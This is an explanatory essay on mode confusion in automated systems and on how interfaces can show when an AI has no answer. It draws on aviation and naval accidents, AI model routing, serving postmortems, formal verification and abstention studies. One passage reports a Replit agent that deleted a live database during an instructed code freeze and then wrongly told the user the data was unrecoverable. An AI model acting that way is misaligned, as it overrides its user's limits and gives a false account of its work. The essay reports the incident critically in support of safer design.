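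During the briefing, the captain had correctly worked out that the approach needed a 3.3-degree angle. The aircraft then descended at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of roughly 800. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in vertical speed mode but could not establish why. The captain may have forgotten to change modes, pressed the wrong button, or meant to use vertical speed and entered the number from the briefing out of habit. The Commission's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) calls such a mix-up "quite probable" and a fault in the control panel very improbable.

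The cockpit showed which mode was active, but on the control panel the digits were three times as large as the letters that showed what they meant. The main flight display also named the mode and drew a white box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot could read that text only when looking within about two degrees of it. If the captain had pressed the wrong button, the crew would have had to notice that an expected change was missing.

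Air Inter's pilots learned to check every autopilot setting on the main display. They could not check the descent setting there, because the display showed the selected heading, speed and altitude but not the selected descent rate or angle. The guidance bars on the same display were centred because the aircraft was following its target. Centred bars normally mean that nothing is wrong, but in this case the target itself was wrong.

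The crew had less than a minute to notice. About 40 seconds before impact, the vertical speed reading should have turned amber. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain extended the airbrakes because the aircraft was flying too fast, apparently without asking why it was gaining speed. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway after a late change of plan, and they skipped required height checks. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. Air Inter had not fitted its aircraft with a system that warns pilots when the ground is close.

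The commission said it could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the cockpit's layout and the accident, but it considered the design likely to encourage such mix-ups, particularly under a sudden workload. In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), it asked for the window to show unambiguous units and the main display to show the target value. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the window later showed vertical speed in full, as "-3300", so a pilot could no longer mistake it for an angle by missing a decimal point.

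### USS John S. McCain: a steering failure that never happened

Shortly after five in the morning on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was entering the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time, so he ordered a second sailor, at the neighbouring "lee helm" station, to take over the speed.

During the change, somebody also transferred the steering, at 05:20:39 according to the accident report quoted in Professional Mariner. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no response and reported that the ship had lost its steering. The steering worked throughout, but the sailor in the next seat had control of it without knowing.

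The transfer centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left. Another hidden setting made the turn worse. The controls for the two propeller shafts could be linked, so one adjustment changed both, but the crew had separated them while transferring the speed control. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right shaft kept driving the ship at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. The destroyer turned into the path of a tanker, and the collision killed ten sailors and injured 48.

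Each sailor's screen named the station that controlled the steering. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, describe the label as a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary document type. The lee helmsman also recalled ticking the box to link the shafts, but the ship's logs showed that the shafts remained separate.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, both sailors had to confirm a transfer of steering, as a safeguard against accidents. The captain had switched to a backup mode because he distrusted the automation, which had issued 63 alerts that month. In the backup mode, another station could take the steering without anyone else's consent. This is useful if an attack has destroyed the bridge, but neither the captain nor the ship's manual made clear to the crew that the backup mode removed the safeguard.

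A large red button would have returned the steering to the helmsman, but nobody pressed it because the crew believed it sent control to a station at the stern. According to the official findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, pressing it would probably have prevented the collision, and the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and lists the backup mode among the contributing factors. The lee helmsman had not slept the night before. The NTSB advised destroyers with this system to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and the Navy decided to install physical throttles and simpler touch screens.

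### AI services that switch models unannounced

People who use an AI service often choose a model by name and expect a certain quality and manner from it. If the service sends a request to a different model, the user, much like the helmsman, sees a setting on the screen that no longer describes what the system is doing.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different model. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a safety router that selected a model separately for each message. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

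OpenAI had a serious reason for the router, since a person in crisis may need a more careful answer than the selected model would give. But disclosure on request helps only users who already suspect a change, and because the router worked message by message, they would have had to keep asking.

OpenAI later changed this policy several times. In early October 2025, it began sending sensitive messages to an updated version of its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and continued to name the model on request. In December, it largely stopped automatically switching people on its free and cheapest plans to reasoning models. They received a fast model by default and could select the reasoning model themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI also introduced routing in its coding tools, which could send a GPT-5.3-Codex request to the less capable GPT-5.2 if it looked like risky cybersecurity work.

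### Degraded answers under an unchanged name

A service can also run the selected model badly. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since August:

- **Wrong servers:** From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. The share was 0.8 per cent at first, but a routine change in late August raised it to 16 per cent in the worst hour.
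- **Corrupted text:** A faulty setting occasionally made models produce very unlikely words, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- **Wrong word choices:** An error in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips sometimes excluded the most probable next word.

Users saw the usual model name and a fluent answer. During the routing fault, about 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none. That made the complaints look inconsistent and the fault harder to find.

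Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company corrected the faults, promised more sensitive tests and began running quality checks continuously on the systems that serve users.

A mode indicator could not have warned these users at the time, because Anthropic's systems had not detected the degradation. Where detection is unreliable, the operator needs regular test questions with known answers, like the test alarms described earlier.

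A second Anthropic postmortem, published in April 2026, covered Claude Code and included a deliberate change. In March, to reduce long waits, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. Anthropic tried to make the setting more visible with startup notices and a selector in the interface, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have seen the notices and been content with medium, but the result still shows how strongly a default determines which mode people end up in. After complaints that Claude had become less capable, Anthropic reversed the change in April.

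### A code freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to observe a code freeze, meaning it should change nothing without permission. But the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

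Lemkin believed the system was in a protected mode, but Replit's software had no such mode. The freeze was an instruction in the conversation, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. An agent's reply that it understands the freeze is poor evidence that its access is restricted, because the language model writes the reply while a separate set of permissions determines what its tools can do.

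Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, worked on easier restoration from backups, and announced a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change the code. The separation would have protected Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored the instruction again.

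### A formal test for mode confusion

Designers can look for some of these problems before anybody uses the system. Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, compare a model of the machine with a model of what its user can know. The test works as follows:

1. Describe the machine as a set of states, with the events that move it from one state to another.
2. Decide which states the operator must be able to tell apart to do the job.
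3. Describe what a person who has learned the manual and reads the display will believe, and which events change that belief.
4. Start the two models together and follow every possible event. If the operator can recognise the event, both models move. If the display shows nothing, only the machine moves.
5. Flag every combination in which the belief and the machine differ in a way that matters for the job. Also flag any event that the machine allows but the user's model does not.

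Degani and Heymann call events that are only partly visible "masked". For example, the same chime might sound when a data feed is lost and when it returns. The user's model then has to change state based on the chime alone, as the operator would.

Suppose the breaker system has three modes. In LIVE, all data feeds work and approving a proposal opens the breaker. In DEGRADED, one feed is missing, so the proposal may be wrong, but approving it still opens the breaker. In REPLAY, approving a proposal does not open the breaker. The operator starts a replay with a command, and it ends automatically when the recording runs out. A feed can fail or return at any time, even during a replay, so the system may switch from REPLAY to either LIVE or DEGRADED.

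The screen says only RUNNING. The operator begins in LIVE, knows it, and changes that belief only on starting a replay. Following every event from there leads to six combinations:

| Machine | Operator believes | How it arises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | LIVE | Starting point | Agree |
| REPLAY, all feeds working | REPLAY | Operator starts a replay | Agree |
| REPLAY, one feed missing | REPLAY | A feed fails during the replay | Agree |
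| DEGRADED | LIVE | A feed fails in live operation | Flag |
| LIVE | REPLAY | The replay ends by itself | Flag |
| DEGRADED | REPLAY | A feed fails during the replay, which then ends | Flag |

The last two rows show the most dangerous combinations. An operator who thinks they are still practising may press "approve" to see what happens, and open a real breaker. If a colleague can start a replay from another desk, the test reveals two more combinations in which the machine is in REPLAY but the operator believes it is LIVE. The operator may then think they have relieved an overload when no breaker has moved.

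Replacing RUNNING with the name of the current mode removes all the flagged combinations, provided that the operator reads it. The manual can still cause trouble if, for example, it states that a replay always returns the system to the mode it came from. If a feed fails during a replay that began in LIVE, the system goes to DEGRADED instead. The test flags this because the user's model does not include a feed failure during a replay. The designers can correct the manual or show the state of the feeds during replays.

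Four machine states are few enough to check by hand. Ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 states, and if the operator can be right or wrong about each setting, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations of machine state and belief. John Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002) therefore uses a model checker, a program that automatically explores every reachable state, to examine the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. The program, called Murphi, found a known problem in which a pilot's adjustment, made while the aircraft is about to level off, cancels the levelling-off and lets the aircraft climb past its assigned altitude. Model checkers also show designers the events that lead to a disagreement between the machine's state and the operator's belief.

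The result is reliable only if both models are accurate. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that formal verification proves properties of a suitably scaled model, which leaves open whether the real system and its users behave that way. The usual assumption that the operator reads the whole display is especially optimistic. The Air Inter panel distinguished "-33" from "-3.3", and the destroyer's screens named the station in control, so a test that assumed the crews read those details could pass both designs. Designers can remove a small label from the user's model and run the search again. If a dangerous combination then appears, safety depends on someone noticing that label.

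### Designing a mode indicator

A mode indicator should get the mode from the executor, because the executor determines what a command will do. Otherwise, a replay program may display REPLAY while a fault leaves its approve button connected to the live system. Similarly, according to the FAA, European certification rules for the A320's autopilot required an indication of the active mode and did not accept the position of the selection button as one. A menu in an AI service is like that button, since it records what the user asked for. The executor's report needs an age limit, like any other reading. If no recent report has arrived, the screen should show "MODE UNKNOWN" instead of the last known mode.

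The mode indicator has to stay visible wherever the operator can act. For B7, that means placing it beside the approve button, in text at least as large as the proposal. On the Air Inter panel, the digits were much larger than the letters that explained them. Building the meaning into the value or command itself is better still. If the button reads "Open real breaker B7" in LIVE and "Practise opening B7" in REPLAY, the operator doesn't have to combine information from two parts of the screen.

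Every output should also carry the mode that produced it. A proposal made in DEGRADED may still be on the screen after the missing feed returns, and an indicator that now reads LIVE would make it look sounder than it is. The stamp on each proposal should name the mode at the time, any missing inputs, and the model that answered, for example "DEGRADED, Eastfield feed missing, overload model 3.2". Like the permanent labels on replayed views, this stamp stays visible during scrolling and in screenshots. In an AI service, the server that handled the request should supply the stamp, because a language model asked which model it is may simply produce a plausible name. The stamp should also include the server's configuration, because the model's name was correct even for Anthropic's misrouted requests.

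When the mode changes without a command from the operator, the screen should show the change and the reason for it until the operator acknowledges the notice. An operator who is looking elsewhere can miss a box that vanishes after ten seconds. The International Maritime Organization is drafting a similar requirement for ships that steer themselves. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the crew and the operator. But notices lose their value if they come too often. Repeated alarms led the destroyer's captain to distrust the system, and he then chose the mode with fewer safeguards.

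Finally, the executor should refuse commands that the current mode does not allow, which protects an operator who has overlooked every label. The proposal's digest can include the mode, so that an approval given in LIVE becomes invalid if the system changes to DEGRADED before execution. Replit's separation of databases follows the same principle, because it limits what the agent can reach whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

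*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested fixed checks on the commands of AI agents in a simulated chemical plant. The checks covered the evidence for a command, the agent's authority, and the plant's procedures and limits. With the smallest of four language models, the plant shut down in 13 of 20 fault scenarios when the only check was whether the plant could execute a command, in 7 with the fixed checks, and in 15 when another language model judged the commands. The experiment did not test checks on the operating mode separately, but it supports using simple rules rather than a second model to decide which commands to refuse.

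Vyas and Mercangöz also warn that a check can be too strict and reject a helpful command. If DEGRADED blocked every command to B7, the operator could not relieve a real overload while a minor feed was down. The executor could instead refuse the AI's proposals in that mode and still accept commands the operator enters directly.

### Whether operators notice the indicator

Even pilots, who are among the most thoroughly trained users of mode indicators, often fail to look at them. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during a flight of about an hour in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the displays that showed the automation's settings. They frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves or to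 notice modes that had changed automatically. In other cases they looked at the indicator but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

These results weaken the case for relying on a permanent label. Pilots look at speed and altitude because those values change constantly and guide the next action, whereas a mode label seldom changes. A B7 operator would have a similar reason to watch the power flow and ignore the word LIVE. Placing the mode inside the approve button should help, since the operator has to look there to act, but the study did not test that design.

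Research on driving automation also suggests that a visible indicator may not be enough. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, showed 80 people videos of a Mercedes-Benz with its driving assistance switched on. Half had received a short introduction to the display's symbols, but most people in both groups struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead. An indicator for B7 should therefore describe consequences, such as "one feed missing, check line 12 by phone", because the word DEGRADED alone leaves the operator to work them out.

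Even an operator who notices a change at once needs time to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that taking over control of a highly automated inland vessel can be expected to take more than 20 seconds, even in simplified situations. They also cite a study in which people did worse when supervising three vessels than when supervising one. If B7 opens automatically after 30 seconds unless somebody objects, a 20-second delay leaves only 10 seconds to examine the grid. The delay may be different in a control room, so designers should measure it there before deciding how long the operator has to object.

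This evidence favours rules that still work when nobody is looking. Stamps and permanent labels help attentive operators and later investigators. An executor that can refuse to act also protects inattentive operators, as does the two-person confirmation that the destroyer's backup mode removed.

### Fewer modes or better labels

Some designers argue for removing modes, because each additional mode gives people more chances to mistake one mode for another. A system with n modes allows n × (n − 1) such errors, so three modes allow six and six modes allow thirty. Labeling the modes does not reduce that number. Larry Tesler, who worked on early graphical interfaces at Xerox, campaigned for software without modes for much of his career.

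Several of the responses described above took this approach. The NTSB wanted destroyers to stay in computer-assisted steering except in emergencies, which would leave one mode for ordinary use instead of several. OpenAI's December 2025 change gave many users a single default model instead of an automatic choice they could not see. Replit instead added a planning mode, so users now have to know whether they are in it, but mistaking the mode matters less if the agent cannot reach the live data.

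The argument is strongest for modes that exist for convenience. The breaker system does not need REPLAY on the live screen, because operators can review recordings on a separate computer with no connection to the executor. This removes the danger of an operator using a live machine while believing they are practising, as long as the two computers look too different to mix up.

When people need to switch modes, they make fewer errors if they have to keep the mode active themselves. *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* (Abigail Sellen, Gordon Kurtenbach and William Buxton, 1992) showed this using a text editor with separate modes for typing and for giving commands. Holding down a foot pedal to stay in a mode prevented more errors than a change in screen colour. A control room could similarly make a risky override work only while the operator holds down a key. This method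 would not suit a mode that lasts for hours or one that the system enters by itself.

Designers can also hide differences that do not affect the job. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure for generating interfaces and user manuals, focusing on their information content rather than their appearance. In the breaker example, the display can show a single REPLAY mode whether or not a feed has failed, because approval moves nothing in either case. The difference matters only when the replay ends, and the display can show it then.

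LIVE and DEGRADED cannot share a name in the same way. Feeds fail whether or not the system has a mode for it, and a single label would bring back the RUNNING display. The designers could have the system make no proposals while an important feed is missing, so that the operator never has to judge a proposal made without it. But the proposal list would then be empty both during a failure and when the grid is healthy.

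## Showing that the system has no answer

An empty proposal list, a zero or a green light can mean either that all is well or that nothing has been checked. FirstEnergy's alarms were silent during the 2003 blackout because the alarm system had failed.

### Six reasons for an empty list

An empty list can have at least six causes, which call for different responses:

| Cause | Example for B7 | What the operator should do |
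|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | The AI checked all 40 lines with current data and found no overload | Carry on as normal |
| Too uncertain | The readings fit a faulty sensor almost as well as a real overload | Get more evidence, for instance by phoning the substation, and decide without the AI |
| Failed | The AI crashed at 13:58 | Treat everything since 13:58 as unchecked, monitor the grid by other means and report the fault |
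| Not run | A technician paused the automatic checks and forgot to restart them | Find out why they are off before restarting them, and monitor by other means until then |
| Inputs missing or stale | The Eastfield feed stopped at 14:00:05 | Get that reading another way |
| Refused by policy | A rule bars the AI from proposing switching while a repair crew is on the line | Follow the rule, or ask someone with the authority to grant an exception |

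Only the first cause justifies carrying on as normal, so the screen should state it with a message such as "Checked 40 of 40 lines at 14:12:00. No overload found." If the message shows "37 of 40", the operator knows that three lines still need checking. A green light should likewise show only after a recent successful check, and turn grey once that check passes its age limit.

Several causes can apply at once. If the Eastfield feed fails, the AI may still have sound results for the other 39 lines, so the screen needs to show a status for each line and for the whole list.

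### A status for every piece of evidence

Software often loses the cause before it draws the screen. A database times out and returns nothing, the next program turns nothing into zero, and the page prints "0 overloads". Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, a method for specifying and testing AI agents, addresses this by giving each required piece of evidence one of four statuses:

- *Resolved*: the lookup returned a value, such as 430 MW.
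- *Empty match*: the lookup worked but found no matching record.
- *Lookup error*: the lookup itself failed.
- *Stale*: the value is too old for the decision.

The software stores the status separately from the value, so a failed lookup cannot be mistaken for a number. If a required item is unresolved, the agent must abstain or hand the decision to a person, and it must name the missing item. It must never turn an empty match or a lookup error into a default such as zero or "false". Song gives the example of an agent that reports "no outage" because it could not reach the monitoring data.

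An empty match is the hardest status to interpret. If a search for faults at Eastfield finds no records, there may have been no faults, or the database may not cover Eastfield. Song lets the people responsible for the agent decide, for each source, whether its coverage is good enough to treat an empty match as a real negative.

These statuses describe single pieces of evidence, so they can't replace the six causes above. The AI can still be too uncertain to answer when every reading is resolved, for example if two sensors disagree, and a check that never ran has no evidence to label. The system therefore needs a status for its overall outcome as well. Song distinguishes abstaining because the evidence is inadequate, escalating a risky decision to a responsible person, and asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request. For example, if two substations each have a breaker called B7, the agent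 should ask which one the operator means.

The interface also has to show the system's status to the operator unchanged. Song warns that a page can display a result of "insufficient evidence" as a green "Confirmed" card, and sets the rule that "the interface may not show more certainty than the backend has". The same applies after a command if the executor loses contact before the breaker reports its position. A label such as "status unconfirmed" is then more accurate than "open", which would be a guess. Song illustrates the method with worked examples but has not tested it in a controlled experiment.

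### Empty results that are wrong

Software can show that a lookup failed only if the data source reports the failure, and some sources report success instead. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined commercial data services that AI agents use as tools. On one, a search for the job type "internship" returned an empty list with the standard success code. The service did not recognise the word, but the reply looked the same as if no such jobs existed.

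The researchers sent altered queries to several services. When a service explained the allowed values only in its written documentation, 19 of 32 queries failed silently. When the service also published the rule in a form that software can check, none did.

A partial result can mislead in a similar way. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". The limit does little harm while everyone knows about it, but it becomes serious when the agent concludes that a record does not exist because it is not among the first 1,000.

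An explicit error message helps when the service detects that a request has failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) cites research in which such a message stopped agents from making up answers. But the paper also points out that a search tool cannot detect that it missed the relevant document. Designers can catch some of these cases by running a second query that must return something. If a search for overloads at Eastfield finds nothing, the system can search for all lines at Eastfield. If that list is empty too, the problem is probably in the search.

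### Chow's rule for uncertain answers

When the AI has all its inputs and is merely unsure, a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 can determine whether it should answer. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the AI's most probable answer has probability p, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when d is less than 1 − p, so the AI should

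abstain if p < 1 − d

With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. If the AI's most probable explanation is an overload, with a probability of 0.75, the expected loss is 0.25 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining, so it should abstain. At 0.85, the expected loss for answering falls to 0.15, so it should answer. When there are only two possible answers, the more probable one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the AI never abstains if d is 0.5 or more.

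The decision to answer or abstain depends only on whether p is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that with d = 0.2, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. But the rule is guaranteed to be optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. If a model reports 0.9 in cases where it is right only 70 per cent of the time, the expected cost of answering is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 cost of abstaining. The model should abstain, but the rule lets it answer. Designers therefore need to compare the model's stated probabilities with its record on past cases before they set a threshold.

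For B7, a missed overload is also worse than a false alarm. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed overload, 1 for a false alarm and still 0.2 for abstaining. If the probability of an overload is q, the expected penalty is 1 − q for reporting "overload" and 5q for reporting "no overload". Abstaining has a lower expected penalty than either report when q is between 0.04 and 0.8. At a 10 per cent chance of an overload, the original rule would have the AI report "no overload", since that is 90 per cent likely to be right. With the unequal penalties the AI should abstain, because the expected penalty for reporting "no overload" is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

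### A failed component has no probability

Chow's rule assumes that the AI has examined the case and produced a probability, so it does not apply to a crashed model. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty, which gives information about the case, from failure, which gives information about the system.

The operator should respond differently to an uncertain result than to a crash. An uncertain result concerns one line, and measuring that line again may settle it. A crash leaves every line unchecked, and more evidence about B7 won't fix the software. Rerunning the software may get past a brief failure, but it will seldom resolve ambiguous evidence.

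Confusing the two is especially dangerous when software records a failure as a number. If a model crashes and leaves an overload probability of 0.0, Chow's rule treats that value as complete certainty that there is no overload.

### An image detector that turned failures into verdicts

Singh and colleagues found this fault in their own software, Quorum, which estimates whether AI generated a picture. Quorum runs three detectors. One of them, AIDE, comes in three differently trained versions, so the system collects five scores, each from 0 (real) to 1 (AI-generated). Another model combines the scores into a single probability.

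In an early version, every detector returned 0.0, the score for "confidently real", if it could not read an image. The same code had produced the combining model's training data, so that model had also learned from these false scores.

Another fault hid missing scores completely. On Apple computers, an error in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, made all three versions of AIDE return NaN ("not a number"), a marker for an invalid result. The combining model calculated a verdict from the two remaining scores, and the system presented it as a consensus of all five scores without a warning. The same document received a probability of 1.00 in one run and 0.02 in another.

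The team then made failure a separate kind of result. The system now names the detectors that gave no score, and it refuses to give a verdict if all of them fail. Ordinary images did not put this design to the test, because no detector failed on any of the 2,080 images in the two test sets. Singh and colleagues therefore constructed 14 awkward inputs, including damaged files, unusual colour formats and extreme shapes. The system coped with most of them and correctly refused the files that no detector could read, but it gave absurd verdicts on two odd shapes:

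| Image | Scores missing | Surviving scores | Combined probability that AI made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single pixel | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 0.9985 |
| A strip of 4,096 by 3 pixels | 3 of 5 | 0.2824 and 0.2245 | 0.9991 |

In both cases, every working detector rated the image as more likely real, but the system reported near-certainty that it was AI-generated. The system showed a warning about the missing detectors alongside that number.

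The combining model was never trained on scores marked as missing, so its response to them was arbitrary. When the researchers gave it no scores, it returned 0.9995, compared with 0.0006 for five zeros. Replacing 0.0 with a marker for missing data had therefore moved the output from one extreme to the other. Filling the gaps with each detector's average score gave 0.5990, much closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

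The researchers fixed this with a quorum rule, which allows a verdict only if at least two different kinds of detector are working. The three versions of AIDE count as one kind because they prepare images with the same code, and they failed together on both odd shapes. Only one detector worked on the single pixel, so under the rule the system abstains. The rule permits a verdict on the strip because two detectors worked. There the researchers bypassed the combining model and averaged the two scores, which gave 0.2535, in line with both detectors. Neither the rule nor the averaging required retraining.

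Singh and colleagues recommend handling faults with fixed rules outside the trained model, where people can inspect them, rather than retraining the combining model on data with gaps. Retraining worked well when the researchers removed scores at random. But real failures are not random, as the AIDE versions showed, and a model can learn only from failures that its designers have recorded or imagined.

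The study covers a single system and inputs built to break it, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. The quorum rule also doesn't measure whether the surviving detectors are accurate. On 80 screenshots, none of the detectors performed measurably better than chance, even though all of them were working.

A control room could apply the same rule to B7 by requiring two independent estimates of the flow before the AI proposes anything. Three estimates that all depend on the Eastfield feed should count as one.

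### Two experiments on showing an abstention

Even a well-founded abstention helps only if the person who sees it decides well. Designers often estimate the benefit by assuming that people will perform as they would without AI. Two experiments tested that assumption and found that people behave differently when they know the AI has abstained.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The researchers used 80 photographs that an AI had been too uncertain to classify, chosen so that its best guess was right exactly half the time. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions, which differed in whether participants were told on screen that the AI had deferred to a person and whether they were shown the AI's guess.

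| Share of correct answers | AI's guess withheld | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column follows from the averages in the paper. People did best when they knew the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message may have prompted people to concentrate on a difficult picture, though they did not test this.

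Showing people the AI's wrong guesses did more harm than showing them its correct ones did good. Without any mention of deferral, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People and the AI tended to find the same photographs difficult. Correct guesses therefore added little, because most people would have given the same answer anyway, while wrong guesses could still lead more people to abandon a correct answer.

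Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients who were severely short of breath. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them, and each disease had its own standard treatment.

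Every clinician first judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six cases, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few of the correct ones. The researchers already knew the diagnoses, so they could decide exactly which predictions to withhold. They compared decisions about the diseases for which the AI had made, or would have made, one of these mostly wrong predictions:

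| Treatment decisions | No AI | AI's predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions clearly reduced accuracy. Accuracy partly recovered when the AI abstained, and the remaining gap between 55 and 62 per cent could be due to chance. But the whole recovery came from clinicians giving fewer unneeded treatments. They missed as many needed treatments when the AI abstained as when it gave wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

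Before they could continue, clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Their later decisions still suggest that some of them read the abstention as a sign that the disease was absent.

Prior experience with decision-support tools may make clinicians less likely to miss treatments when the AI abstains. Clinicians who had used such tools missed treatments 2 percentage points more often when the AI abstained than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points for those who had not. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people.

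### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the clinical system could abstain on one diagnosis while still showing others. The wildlife study asked one question per photograph, so an abstention left the whole decision open. In the clinical study, an abstention on pneumonia could appear next to a high score for heart failure, which gave the clinician an explanation for the patient's symptoms and less reason to look for another. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the displayed diagnoses came to mind more easily, or that clinicians took the abstention to mean that there was no diagnosis.

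Bondi and colleagues also compared two ways of presenting difficult photographs to people who already knew that an AI was involved, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared cases where the AI abstained with cases that clinicians had judged before the AI was introduced. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the missed treatments, although it would not easily explain why the rate of unneeded treatments stayed almost the same.

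Overall accuracy can also hide a shift from one kind of error to another. Bondi and colleagues report accuracy but do not separate missed animals from false sightings, so they could have missed a similar shift in their study. They doubt that their result will carry over to other data, tasks or levels of expertise.

The B7 operator's position is closer to the clinicians'. If the screen shows an overload on line 12 and an abstention on line 13, the operator may deal with line 12 and forget line 13.

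The results also affect d, the penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule, because that penalty includes the mistakes people make afterwards. Suppose that the AI's answer would otherwise take effect directly and has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. Clinicians working alone were wrong in 38 per cent of decisions, which makes abstaining look slightly better than answering. But after an abstention they were wrong in 45 per cent, which makes answering better. The difference between 38 and 45 per cent could be due to chance, but designers who base d on people working without AI may still set the threshold in the wrong place.

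### Wording and layout that keep the question open

"The model defers to you" tells the clinician who should decide, but does not explain what the missing score means. A more explicit message would be "Pneumonia: the AI has made no assessment. Pneumonia is still possible. Please assess it yourself." For the grid, it could be "Line 13: not assessed, Eastfield feed missing. An overload is still possible."

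The layout should give an unassessed disease its own row, as large as the others. In the clinical study, predictions appeared as scores on a coloured bar from "unlikely" to "likely". An empty space on such a bar could look like a score of zero, so a hatched pattern or a question mark would be safer. The form could also require a decision on every unassessed disease, with no option selected in advance, before it accepts the treatment plan.

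The order of the information may also matter. If clinicians record their own view of all three diseases before seeing the scores, a high score for heart failure is less likely to make them overlook pneumonia. This takes time with every patient, so it suits serious decisions better than routine ones.

Neither study tested these proposals. "Still possible" might also lead clinicians to treat patients unnecessarily, so a trial would have to count both kinds of error.

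### How people respond to repeated abstentions

Users can dislike being told that a system has no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated a series of 18 AI responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

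Developers who tune a system to its users' ratings could therefore train it to abstain too rarely. Participants also did not think that a system that sometimes refused to answer gave more accurate answers than one that always answered.

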